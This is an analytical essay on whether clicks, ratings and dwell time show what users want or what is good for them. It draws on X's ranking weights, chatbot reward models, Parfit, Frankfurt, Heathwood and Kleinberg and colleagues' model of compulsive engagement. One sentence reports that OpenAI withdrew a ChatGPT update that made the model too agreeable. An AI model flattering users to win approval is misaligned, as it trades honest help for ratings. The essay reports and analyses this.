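# Clicks, Ratings and Dwell Time: Do They Show What Users Want or What They Cannot Resist?

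## From what users do to what is good for them

Engagement signals are records of what people do with an online product, such as which posts they click, what they reply to and how long they keep a video running. Companies that run social feeds, video sites and chatbots use these records to predict what each user will do next and to decide what to show them. Many of these products also collect ratings, which are explicit judgments such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a choice between two answers to the same question.

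Companies and researchers often also treat the same data as evidence of what is good for users. They reason that people click on what they want, and that a product with more clicks or better ratings does more for the people who use it. The first claim is about psychology, and economists have a well-developed theory of how to infer wants from choices. The second is about what makes a life go well, which is a question for moral philosophy. In practice, both depend on what the products record and how they use it.

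### How a ranking system turns behavior into a score

Most feeds run on a recommender system, which *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to display to a user. According to X's undated help page *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, roughly 500 million posts appear on the network each day, and a handful of them reach any one person's screen.

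Software does this in stages. It first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before. A statistical model then scores each candidate for this particular user, and the system sorts the candidates by score and displays the top of the list. The scoring formula that X (2026) published with its code in May of that year is short:

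Final score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

Here P(action_i) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will take action i on this post, such as liking it or replying to it. The company sets a weight for each action. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results.

The best-known example of the method is the formula Twitter used in April 2023, before it was renamed X that July. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Social Media Today listed most of the weights. A like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1 and a reply for 13.5. Opening the author's profile and then liking or replying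 to a tweet counted for 12. Clicking into a conversation counted for 11 if the user replied or liked something there and 10 if the user stayed for two minutes. Watching at least half of a video counted for only 0.005. The largest positive weight, 75, was for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Two weights were negative: −74 for feedback such as "show less often", a block or a mute, and −369 for a report. Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, credits these two figures to Twitter's own documentation.

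The two-minute signal applied only after a user had opened a conversation. The 2023 formula did not count pausing over a tweet while scrolling past it, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. By May 2026, X's published list of fifteen predicted actions included dwell, the time a user spends on a post. On 13 August 2026, X released the weights it uses in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian technology news site, gives most of them. The dwell weight is less certain because it comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code.

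| Predicted behavior | Weight, April 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | no such term | 20 |
| Following the author | no such term | 4 |
| Time on the post | 10 for two minutes inside the conversation | 0.004 per second |
| "Not interested" | −74, in one term with blocks and mutes | −43.2 |
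| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights in such a table multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, so they don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code a day after the release to correct that misreading. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the total noticeably.

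Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives a user a 4% chance of liking a post about gardening, a 0.5% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.003% chance of reporting it. Under the August 2026 weights, the post scores 0.020 + 0.025 + 0.020 − 0.007, or 0.058. A post about a political quarrel, with a 1% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply, the same chance of a copied link and a 0.01% chance of a report, scores 0.005 + 0.100 + 0.020 − 0.023, or 0.102. The user is a quarter as likely to like the quarrel and about three times as likely to report it, but it ranks higher because of the expected replies, which the formula counts the same whatever the reason for them.

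Dwell time enters the same sum as a predicted number of seconds. By JOPR's figures, the separate yes-or-no prediction that a user will dwell on a post has a weight of zero. A predicted dwell of 125 seconds would add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. JOPR warns that this comparison uses only the coefficients, and that other processing in the model may change what dwell contributes in a real feed. After computing the total, X marks down repeated posts by one author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and reorders the list for variety.

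Other companies predict similar behaviors. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. Platforms change their weights often, so such figures quickly become outdated. Twitter updated its published file soon after releasing it.

A chatbot has no list of posts to sort, and there ratings do their main work earlier, in training. In the usual method people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that assigns each answer a number r, so that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B comes out as

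P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two numbers are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's number is two points higher, it predicts that about 88% of people will choose A. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with a high r, and they can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in much the same way. Like a feed, the system learns to predict a human reaction and favors whatever gets that reaction.

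### What companies say they optimize

On its page for the *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, Meta writes that it wants people to see content they enjoy and find interesting, and that its models therefore help select the "content you're most likely to engage with". Its page for the *Facebook Feed AI system* has the same opening but describes predictions of what users will find "most relevant and valuable". The models predict behavior, and Meta presents these predictions as a way to show users what they enjoy or value.

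X makes the same move in fewer words. Its documentation calls the weighted sum a relevance score and says the negative weights push down posts the user would probably dislike. X also says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the model learns what is relevant to a person from that person's history of likes, replies and shares. X's account is unusually easy to check against its code, but the check can't be complete. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X held back the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

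In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI also says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness that go beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable.

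The same post names two measures that OpenAI watches. One is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which the company takes to show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The other is whether they subscribe for the long haul, which it expects people to do if ChatGPT really helps them. Both are still measures of what users do, so although OpenAI does not infer benefit from minutes and clicks, it does infer it from other behavior. Return visits may well be better evidence. The post gives no figures, so an outsider cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gives each measure when it decides which version of the model to release.

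### Revealed preference and the satisfaction of preferences

The idea that behavior shows what people want has an earlier, formal version in economics. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumer demand from choices alone, without any assumption about shoppers' satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, she has revealed a preference for A over B. Samuelson then required her choices to be consistent: she will buy B only when A costs more than B. Later economists proved that if a person's choices meet a somewhat stronger version of this condition, they can be described as maximizing a utility function, a numerical ranking of everything the person could have bought.

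This theory shows how to summarize choices in a ranking, and on a strict reading a "preference" is only the pattern in those choices. Feeds and chatbots need a looser and more ambitious notion of preference, one that explains the behavior and that a company could serve. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe the working assumption: "To understand what users want, platforms look at what users do." They call it a kind of revealed-preference assumption and find it throughout the models that platforms build of their users. In their view, it can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. Milli and colleagues likewise describe engagement-based ranking as a system that takes a user's engagement with an item to indicate that the user wants to see it. They tested the assumption by asking Twitter users about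 the tweets in their own feeds.

Clicking also differs from shopping in Samuelson's example, where the shopper knows the baskets and their prices. A user who clicks a headline has not yet read the article and is choosing among items the system has already picked. At most, the click could reveal which of those items the user preferred, judging by the headlines.

According to the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes better to the extent that their desires are satisfied. This theory competes with hedonism, on which only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go better, and with objective-list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. A desire is satisfied, in this sense, when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not they feel satisfied. Someone who asks a chatbot whether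 his business plan will fail, and really wants to know, gets what he wants from an accurate but unwelcome answer, even if he gives it a thumbs-down.

Few defenders of the theory count every desire. Many count only the desires a person would have if well informed, because people want things under false beliefs about them. Another common restriction responds to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveler meets a stranger with what looks like a fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without the traveler ever hearing of it. The traveler's desire is satisfied, yet it is hard to believe that this made the traveler's life go better. Cases like this create the need for the narrower notion of a welfare-relevant desire, one whose satisfaction makes the person's own life go better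 according to a given theory of well-being.

Both views use the word "preference", which makes them easy to confuse. Revealed preference concerns how an observer can find out what a person prefers, while preference-satisfaction theory concerns what is good for that person. Either can be true without the other. A hedonist can accept that a click is perfect evidence of a want and still deny that fulfilling wants matters in itself. Someone who accepts preference-satisfaction theory can hold that a person's considered desires determine how well her life goes, and that what she clicks at one in the morning is poor evidence of those desires.

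Defining preferences as patterns of choice makes "she preferred it" true of every click, but "preferred" then no longer refers to the kind of desire that preference-satisfaction theory is about. The definition therefore does not show that what users choose is good for them.

### The inference in five steps

Inferring a benefit from recorded behavior requires both claims, and then adding up the results over many people. The first four steps concern one user and one item, such as a video or an answer. The fifth concerns an aggregate, such as minutes per day or average rating, and what a rise in it means.

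1. The user did it or rated it highly. The product has recorded a click, a reply, two minutes of viewing or a thumbs-up.
2. So the user wanted it. This breaks if the behavior came from habit, annoyance, a slip of the thumb or a compulsive urge, which is an impulse that moves people to act against their own settled wish.
3. The want is welfare-relevant. This breaks if the want rests on a false belief, concerns only other people's lives, or is for something that does the user no good on the theory of well-being in question.
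4. So getting it benefited the user. This breaks if the item did not deliver what the user wanted from it, or if it cost more than it gave, for instance in lost sleep.
5. So a higher metric means more benefit. This breaks if the additional clicks, minutes or good ratings come from different causes than the earlier ones did, or displace something that was better for the user.

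## What a click can express: desire, habit, provocation or compulsion

A deliberate click shows that the user wanted to click, but only in a very broad sense of "want". In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt points out that someone can want to do a thing while feeling nothing at the prospect, not knowing that he wants it, wanting to refrain from it, or even preferring to die rather than do it. If wanting covers all of these cases, then everyone who taps a video on purpose wanted to tap it, and a company that learns this has learned almost nothing about the user. It would have to know why the user tapped, and the log records the same tap whether the reason was a considered desire, a habit, anger, a headline that promised something else, a lack of anything better to look at, or a compulsive urge.

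### What makes an urge compulsive

A compulsive urge is hard to resist and moves a person to act against their own settled wish. A settled wish is one the person holds before and after the act and would stand by on reflection, so a passing thought that it is getting late does not count. Someone who watches one more video than he meant to, but could easily have stopped, is only being careless.

Writers on addiction disagree about how hard a desire must be to resist before it counts as compulsion. According to *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, laypeople and scientists both commonly think of compulsion as an irresistible desire that overcomes a person's better judgment. Aristotle set a stricter standard, under which a person acts under compulsion only if he contributes nothing to what happens, as when a wind carries him off. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points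 out that hardly anyone now claims drug use meets Aristotle's standard. People with addictions sometimes resist temptation, cut down for a while in response to rewards or threats, and often choose when to take drugs. The review argues that a weaker, "motivational" sense of compulsion fits them better. Psychological therapy works only if some patients can influence their own symptoms, so, according to *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?*, behavior can be a symptom of a disorder and still be voluntary.

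An urge can be compulsive even if the user can sometimes resist it. A user who closes the app when his boss walks in may still be acting on a compulsive urge at midnight. Stronger evidence of compulsion is that he doesn't act on reasons he accepts, for example when he has an exam at nine, agrees that this is a good reason to sleep, and keeps watching.

Not enjoying an act is some evidence that it is compulsive, but enjoying it doesn't rule compulsion out. The model case of compulsion is obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* describes how people with the disorder may wash their hands until they injure their skin, despite a conscious desire to do otherwise, and feel mounting anxiety if they try to resist. *Considering the Definition of Addiction* reports a narrow definition on which the compulsive act relieves anxiety and tends to give no pleasure. But plenty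 of smokers enjoy the cigarettes they have resolved to give up, and it would be odd to deny that their urge is compulsive just because they enjoy smoking. Acting on a compulsive urge doesn't by itself amount to having a disorder.

### Other sources of the same click

Companies hope a click expresses a considered desire. The user has some idea of what she will see and what she will give up to see it, wants it anyway, and would say so if someone asked. Her lack of regret afterwards is weaker evidence of this than it seems. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. He might also never have regretted going to the party. If a lack of regret showed which evening was better, each would be better than the other. Parfit suggests asking instead how glad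 he would have been in each case. A viewer who feels fine about the film she watched might have felt far better about the walk she skipped, but the app cannot record how she would have felt about the walk.

Habits can produce clicks without any inner conflict. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2019) reviews 367 apps and browser extensions for limiting device use. It notes that people can pick up a phone to check for notifications automatically, as they might scratch a mosquito bite. Habits can also serve a person's goals. In one of the paper's examples, a woman who wants fewer distractions in company has turned her phone face down so often that she now does it without thinking. A habit becomes a compulsive urge only when it conflicts with a settled wish and persists despite attempts to break it.

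Provocation is harder to classify. A user who replies to a post because it made her angry usually wants something, such as to correct a falsehood or make the author look foolish, and she may stand by her reply the next morning. But wanting to answer the post doesn't mean she wanted to see it or wants more like it, although a ranking formula that rewards expected replies treats her reply as if it did. At other times she regrets replying an hour later. If she has promised herself to stop arguing with strangers and keeps doing it, the provocation has set off a compulsive urge, so the categories can overlap.

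A click on a misleading headline may show a real want, but for something the page does not contain. Someone who taps a headline about a spice that lowers blood pressure wants to know which spice. If the page is an advertisement for supplements, the click still reflects what the reader wanted, but not what they got. Lyngs and colleagues describe a second way clickbait can work, in which its wording and images catch attention automatically and trigger the tap before the reader has weighed anything. One way to distinguish the two is to tell readers what the page really contains and see whether they still open it.

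Finally, the user may have nothing better to do. A patient in a waiting room watches a dull video because the other four on the screen look duller. Kleinberg and colleagues model a related comparison, in which a user's time off the platform has a value that staying has to match. If that value falls, because a friend has moved away or the bus is late, the user may stay longer although nothing on the platform has improved. Staying can still be better for her than leaving, but the longer session is then a sign that her alternatives have got worse.

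Evidence from outside the log can help to separate these explanations. Real cases are messier, but these are the patterns one would expect:

| Source of the click | Wish to stop | Failed attempts to stop | Regret | Enjoyment | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered desire | No | No | Rare | Usual | Stops for a good reason |
| Habit without conflict | No; may never have thought about it | No | Little | Mild or none | Stops easily after noticing |
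| Provocation | Sometimes, after cooling off | Sometimes | Common once the anger passes | Rarely of the post, sometimes of the reply | Weak while angry |
| Misleading headline | Wants to avoid such items | Few, though the trick may work again | Soon after opening | Low | Would not click if told the truth |
| No better option | Wants something better | No | Little | Low | Switches when something better turns up |
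| Compulsive urge | Yes, settled | Yes | Common | Varies | Accepts the reasons and goes on |

Regret alone can't identify a compulsion, since people also regret angry replies and disappointing articles. Failed attempts to stop are the best single piece of evidence, because they show that the person wanted to stop and found it hard.

### Two pairs with identical logs

Suppose that Mara and Joel both open the same video app at ten every night, watch the same videos to the end, and close it at midnight, so their logs match. Mara watches after her children have gone to bed. She has thought about what else she could do with the time, she likes the videos, and she would happily skip them if a friend came round. Joel has wanted to stop for a year. He has promised his wife he will, and he has tried leaving the phone in the kitchen, but every night he has fetched it by ten. He is like the guest in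 Kleinberg and colleagues' example who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will take them away. He is not unusual. Lyngs and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which most smartphone users wanted to change their habits.

By the definition above, Joel acts on a compulsive urge, while Mara acts on a considered desire that has also become a habit. A model trained on their logs would correctly predict the same behavior for both. More detailed data might help tell them apart, for instance if people who later report regret tend to scroll faster. But the company could discover such a pattern only by asking some users whether they regret their evenings.

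Suppose Priya and Tom reply to the same post about a new cycle lane. Priya is delighted with the lane. Tom is furious and spends the next hour in a bad mood. A system that counts replies would record one from each of them and treat both as likely to reply to similar posts. If it also analyzed the wording, it would probably label Tom's reply as angry, but that wouldn't show whether he was glad of the chance to object. To find out, someone would need to know whether he would have chosen to see the post, and whether he would rather be a person who lets such posts pass.

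### Parfit's drug and the sum of satisfied desires

Parfit asks readers to imagine that he is about to inject them with an addictive drug. They will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but becomes very painful if they do not satisfy it within an hour. They will always have ample supplies. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of each day goes on as before.

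Parfit uses the case against what he calls Summative theories of well-being. These add up a person's desires, counting each satisfied one as positive and each unsatisfied one as negative, in proportion to its strength. Suppose, with invented figures, that the morning desire has a strength of 9 and the standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2, counted again each day. The addict gains 9 and loses 2 every day, so after a year the drug has added 2,555 points to his life, and a Summative theory implies that Parfit has done him a great favor. Parfit finds this implausible. Most people would refuse the offer, and if he went ahead they would go on regretting it.

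Parfit prefers Global theories, which count only a person's preferences about some part of their life considered as a whole, or about their whole life. The addict would have preferred not to become addicted, and now prefers to be cured. These theories do not count his separate morning desires for the drug, because he already took them into account in forming that preference. Parfit thinks that in countless ordinary cases, one way of living would satisfy a greater sum of particular desires, but the person would prefer the other, whichever of the two they were living.

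A total of clicks or minutes is a one-by-one count of this sort. Joel's two hours a night come to 730 hours a year, and his wish to be rid of the habit does not reduce that total. In one respect the total is cruder than the theory Parfit rejects, which weighs desires by their strength and subtracts the unsatisfied ones. The negative weights in X's formula apply to reactions to single posts, and the formula has no term for a user's wish to have spent the whole evening differently. A count of an addict's injections would have the same defect, since it would rise every morning and make the addict appear better off each time.

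Parfit's case doesn't count against Mara's 730 hours, because she prefers a life that includes them, so her total and her whole-life preference agree. The case shows only that the two can differ, and finding out whether they do requires a different question. Joel would probably say yes if asked at eleven at night whether he wants the next video, but he would say no if asked whether he wants his evenings to go like this. It would also help to ask him again after a few months without the app, because on Parfit's description the preference should hold whichever way his life has gone.

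Parfit uses pain to argue against a theory that counts desires one by one but leaves out any that the person would prefer not to have. A person in great pain wants very strongly not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be pain if they didn't mind it. The theory would ignore the desire and so imply that great pain isn't bad for them. Similarly, someone looking for an emergency dentist at three in the morning would much prefer to have no urge to search, but a good answer still helps them a lot. A company therefore can't clean up its engagement data just by deleting every click that users wish they had felt no need to make.

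### Frankfurt's test and Heathwood's test

Frankfurt offers another way to sort desires, by whether the person wants to be moved by them. He calls a desire about which of one's own desires should lead to action a second-order volition. He illustrates it with three addicts with the same physiological condition. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. It never does, so he can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

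On this test Joel is an unwilling viewer and Mara a willing one, which matches the verdict so far. But a third viewer could have the same log and never have thought about how he spends his evenings. He neither endorses nor rejects his viewing, so his clicks cannot reveal an endorsement. Frankfurt says that adults act in this way more or less often, and much habitual phone use may be like this. Tom, the angry replier, passes the test if he wants his anger at bad planning to move him, and fails it if he has resolved to ignore such posts. Priya is enthusiastic but could still fail, because she may wish that she were less eager to post.

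Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and a person who has the will she wants may still want things that harm her. He allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously or irresponsibly and can deceive themselves about them. His test is good evidence of whether a click expresses the user's own will, but showing that the click benefits her also requires a theory of well-being.

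Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes a test as part of such a theory. He separates two senses of "desire". In the behavioral sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, for any reason, and the strength of the desire depends on what they would choose. In the other sense, they are genuinely attracted to the thing, which means they find it appealing, feel some enthusiasm for it and tend to look forward to it with pleasure. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters to how well a person's life goes. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. As Heathwood understands the case, the man feels no enthusiasm for this, and it does him no good. Heathwood thinks the same is probably true of Parfit's addict.

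A voluntary click always shows a desire in the behavioral sense, but Heathwood holds that desires in this sense have no bearing on welfare. Economists often prefer the behavioral sense, partly because choices reveal such desires and so make welfare measurable. Heathwood replies that a theory is not true just because it makes welfare easier to measure.

Heathwood's test can disagree with Frankfurt's. If Joel scrolls as listlessly as the man with the radios, he fails both. But if he looks forward to the videos all day and relishes them, he is genuinely attracted to them, and each one does him some good, however much he wishes he could quit. Mara could pass Frankfurt's test and fail Heathwood's if the videos have lost their appeal and she only approves of them as a harmless way to end the day. Tom may find the post repellent and enjoy composing his retort. On Heathwood's theory the enjoyment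 is good for him and the repulsion is bad for him, so the reply alone does not show whether seeing the post was good for him overall. Priya passes Heathwood's test easily if her delight in the cycle lane extends to talking about it.

Heathwood also discusses a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment the smoker most wants, in the behavioral sense, to abstain, and he does. Heathwood still thinks the month was bad for him, because smoking appealed to him strongly and abstaining did not. Joel's first weeks without the app could also be bad for him, even if he is right to give it up.

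### Does satisfying a craving still do some good?

On Heathwood's theory, Parfit was too quick to dismiss the morning injections. *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* uses this point to defend adding up satisfied desires. Heathwood finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants the injection, knows that it is happening, still wants it while it happens, and yet gets no pleasure from it. Parfit's own account of pleasure seems to rule this out, since it counts an experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. But if the injections are pleasant and cost nothing, Parfit has done roughly what a friend does by introducing someone to a healthy food that they come to crave every day. The person still wishes not to be addicted, which Heathwood compares to the wish of someone with a severe religious upbringing to be free of innocent pleasures. If that person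 can't shake off the aversion, he thinks, it is better for them to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker unsatisfied wish.

Heathwood also doubts that Parfit has drawn a clear line around whole-life preferences. Each morning's injection is part of the addict's life, and the addict can consider that part as a whole, so it is not obvious why the desire for it should be left out. The distinction is easier to draw for feeds, because people can have one preference about tonight and another about their nights in general, as Joel does. Parfit and Heathwood disagree about which of these preferences should determine how well his life is going.

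The reply is partly convincing. If a video makes Joel laugh, he gets something out of it even if he wishes to quit. If that wish comes from needless guilt, it is also poor evidence of harm. But the comparison with a new food depends on the drug taking nothing else away from the user. Heathwood himself lists opportunity costs among the usual features of addiction that Parfit's case lacks. Joel gives up two hours, and probably some sleep, to watch videos, so he can gain a little from each one and still be worse off overall. To know whether he is, one would have to compare the evening with what he would otherwise have done.

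The product may also have created the craving it satisfies. Part of the benefit of an addict's injection is that it prevents withdrawal pain, which he would never have faced without the drug. On a given morning he is better off taking it than going without, but he would be better off still without the addiction. Similarly, an app's notifications might make a user worry about what she is missing, and checking the app might relieve the worry for a while. As the worry grew, she would check more often, and a company that counted each check as a benefit would conclude that she was doing better.

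Even someone who fully accepts Heathwood's position could not treat minutes watched as the sum of satisfied desires. Heathwood measures the strength of a desire by how much its object appeals to the person, and he subtracts unsatisfied desires. Joel's log shows the same 120 minutes a night whether he relishes the videos or watches them without interest, and it leaves out the sleep he wanted.

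## A model in which longer sessions can mean less benefit

Joel's 120 minutes a night may contain 20 minutes he wanted and 100 he didn't, or the other way round. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model that divides a session in this way, and used it to work out when a longer session means the user is better off and when it means the user is worse off.

They begin with the party guest, who quickly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, which might be right. But if the guest, like Joel, hopes someone will save him from himself, the refill makes things worse. The host could refill a bowl of salad without worrying, because few people eat more salad than they mean to. Banning chips would also be a mistake, since guests enjoy some of them. The host needs to know what kind of food was in the bowl, and can't tell that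 from the fact that it's empty.

A platform has less information than the host. A restaurant knows the nutritional content of its dishes, but a platform usually can't observe how much good a video does the person watching it. It also has far more items to choose from, and people add new kinds of content every day.

### The wanted and unwanted parts of a session

In the model a user goes through a feed one item at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat her as two decision-makers in one person. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. System 1 reacts to whatever item the user has just seen. The names come from psychology, but the model mostly follows economists' work on people whose present and future selves disagree. Four quantities describe the user and the feed:

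- v, the value, is what an average item is worth to System 2 while it still wants content.
- W, the outside option, is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the span, is the probability, after each item, that System 2 wants another.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item pulls the user on to the next one regardless of whether she wants to continue.

After each item, System 1 responds first because it is faster. If the item appeals to System 1, the user continues to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue.

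The session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as System 2 wants content. The user always sees the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item gives her v but takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere, so her average net benefit from this phase is (v − W)/(1 − q).

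In the second phase System 2 is done, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to System 1. She sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). These items give her nothing and still cost W each. Adding the phases gives

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, System 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so both utility and length are zero. The second phase includes viewers who keep going without noticing as well as those who are fighting the urge, so not every item in it results from a compulsive urge as defined earlier.

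### Sessions of equal length and unequal benefit

Suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.75. Without moreishness, the user watches four items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens when the feed changes.

| Feed | p | q | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moreishness | 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 4 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 8/9 | 3/4 | 12 | 0 |
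| Slightly more moreish still | 0.9 | 3/4 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| Longer span, no moreishness | 0 | 11/12 | 12 | 24 |
| Longer span, some moreishness | 3/4 | 8/9 | 12 | 15 |

Suppose a company moves from the first feed to the second and then the third, testing each change on a random group of users. Sessions lengthen from four items to eight to twelve, while the benefit to the user falls from 8 to zero. After one more small change in the same direction she quits, even though her sessions had been getting longer until then. Kleinberg and colleagues compare her quitting to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement, measured here as session length, always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. If she were still gaining something, the company could make the feed a little more moreish and keep her longer.

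The company in this model takes longer sessions as a sign that users are happy because it can observe only how long they stay, not because it is greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a browser plug-in working purely for the user would make the same mistake if it reranked her feed using only her activity. Profit motives could make the problem worse, but removing them would not solve it.

The last two rows show why more data of the same kind wouldn't help much. Sessions that average twelve items can be worth 0, 15 or 24 to the user. Looking at the full distribution of session lengths instead of the average would let a company distinguish some pairs of feeds but not others. Swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution in this model, so a feed with p = 8/9 and q = 3/4 produces the same session lengths as one with p = 3/4 and q = 8/9. The user wants four of the twelve items in the first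 feed and nine in the second.

### When the more moreish feed is also the better one

A funnier video may be both harder to leave and more worth watching. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting value rise with moreishness, which only did harm in the examples so far. If W stays at 1, q stays at 0.75 and v = 3 + p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average session from four items to five and raises the user's utility from 8 to 9. Beyond 0.5, sessions keep growing but utility falls, because the extra unwanted items reduce utility by more than the better content adds. Engagement peaks at about 15.7 items, when p is about 0.92 and the user's utility is zero.

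A company that started with a dull feed could therefore learn from early experiments that engagement is a good guide to user satisfaction, confirm this with surveys, and then keep relying on engagement after this is no longer true. Even if engagement and satisfaction are related on average, the next increase in engagement may not help users.

The same approach works for design features. If a platform mixes several kinds of content at random, the feed's p, q and v are the weighted averages of theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with little value or moreishness that does nothing to satisfy the wish for content. Suppose a break with value 0, moreishness 0 and span 1 replaces every tenth item in the feed with p = 8/9, so that the feed now has p = 0.8, q = 0.775 and v = 2.7. The average session, counting breaks as items, falls from 12 to about 8.4, and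 the user's utility rises from 0 to about 3.6. In a feed that wasn't moreish, the breaks would only waste her time.

Offering more choices can also help or harm the user. In a version of the model where the user picks from several thumbnails, a longer list gives System 2 better options but is more likely to include a thumbnail that tempts System 1. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting System 1, a list of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one that does. A longer list usually raises engagement further than is good for the user. But Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which a longer list makes the user more selective, so she stays for less time and benefits more.

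### Two ways to diverge, and the conditions for agreement

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general result about these cases. Take any set of feeds that a platform could offer. Let the feed that is best for the user have parameters p_S, q_S and v_S, and let the one that maximizes engagement have p_T, q_T and v_T. If the second feed is strictly more engaging and strictly worse for the user, then at least one of these holds:

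1. p_T > p_S: the engaging feed is more moreish.
2. q_T > q_S and v_T < v_S: the engaging feed has a longer span, but each item is worth less.

To prove this, suppose the engaging feed is no more moreish than the other. Its extra length must then come from the phase in which the user wants to keep watching, so its span is longer. If she is worse off despite watching more items she wants and no more that she doesn't, each wanted item must be worth less to her.

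The second condition involves no lapse of self-control. Suppose someone wants to learn to fix a bicycle. One series teaches her in four clips worth 3 each, for a utility of 8. A padded series takes ten clips worth 1.5 each, for a utility of 5. With p at zero in both, she stays only while she wants to, and each clip in the padded series is worth more to her than her alternative. A platform that maximizes session length would still offer her the padded series. She had no trouble stopping, so asking her about that wouldn't reveal the loss. To notice it, she would have to compare the padded series with one she never saw.

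A second theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a good proxy. If no feed has a moreishness above some small number α, and the values of all feeds lie within β of a common value v₀, then choosing the most engaging feed costs the user at most

2β × (expected length under the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best feed that lasts four items, the loss is at most about 0.96 out of a utility of about 8. The first term grows with session length because the user can lose a little on every item. With α = 0.5 the limit rises to 3.9, which is a weak guarantee.

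So engagement is a good proxy if items are about equally valuable and nobody finds them hard to leave, which may describe a library of reference articles better than a general video feed. The platform doesn't observe either property, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys as one way to learn about them.

### Rational users, misleading clicks

Engagement can mislead even when users never lose control. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study users who always pick the option they value most. On every visit the platform offers two items, and the user takes one or does something else. In the main numerical example, popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone, and doing something else has a base value of 0. Niche items have a high base value, (1 − f)/f, for a small share f of users and a base value of −1 for everyone else. A random term varies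 each option's appeal from visit to visit.

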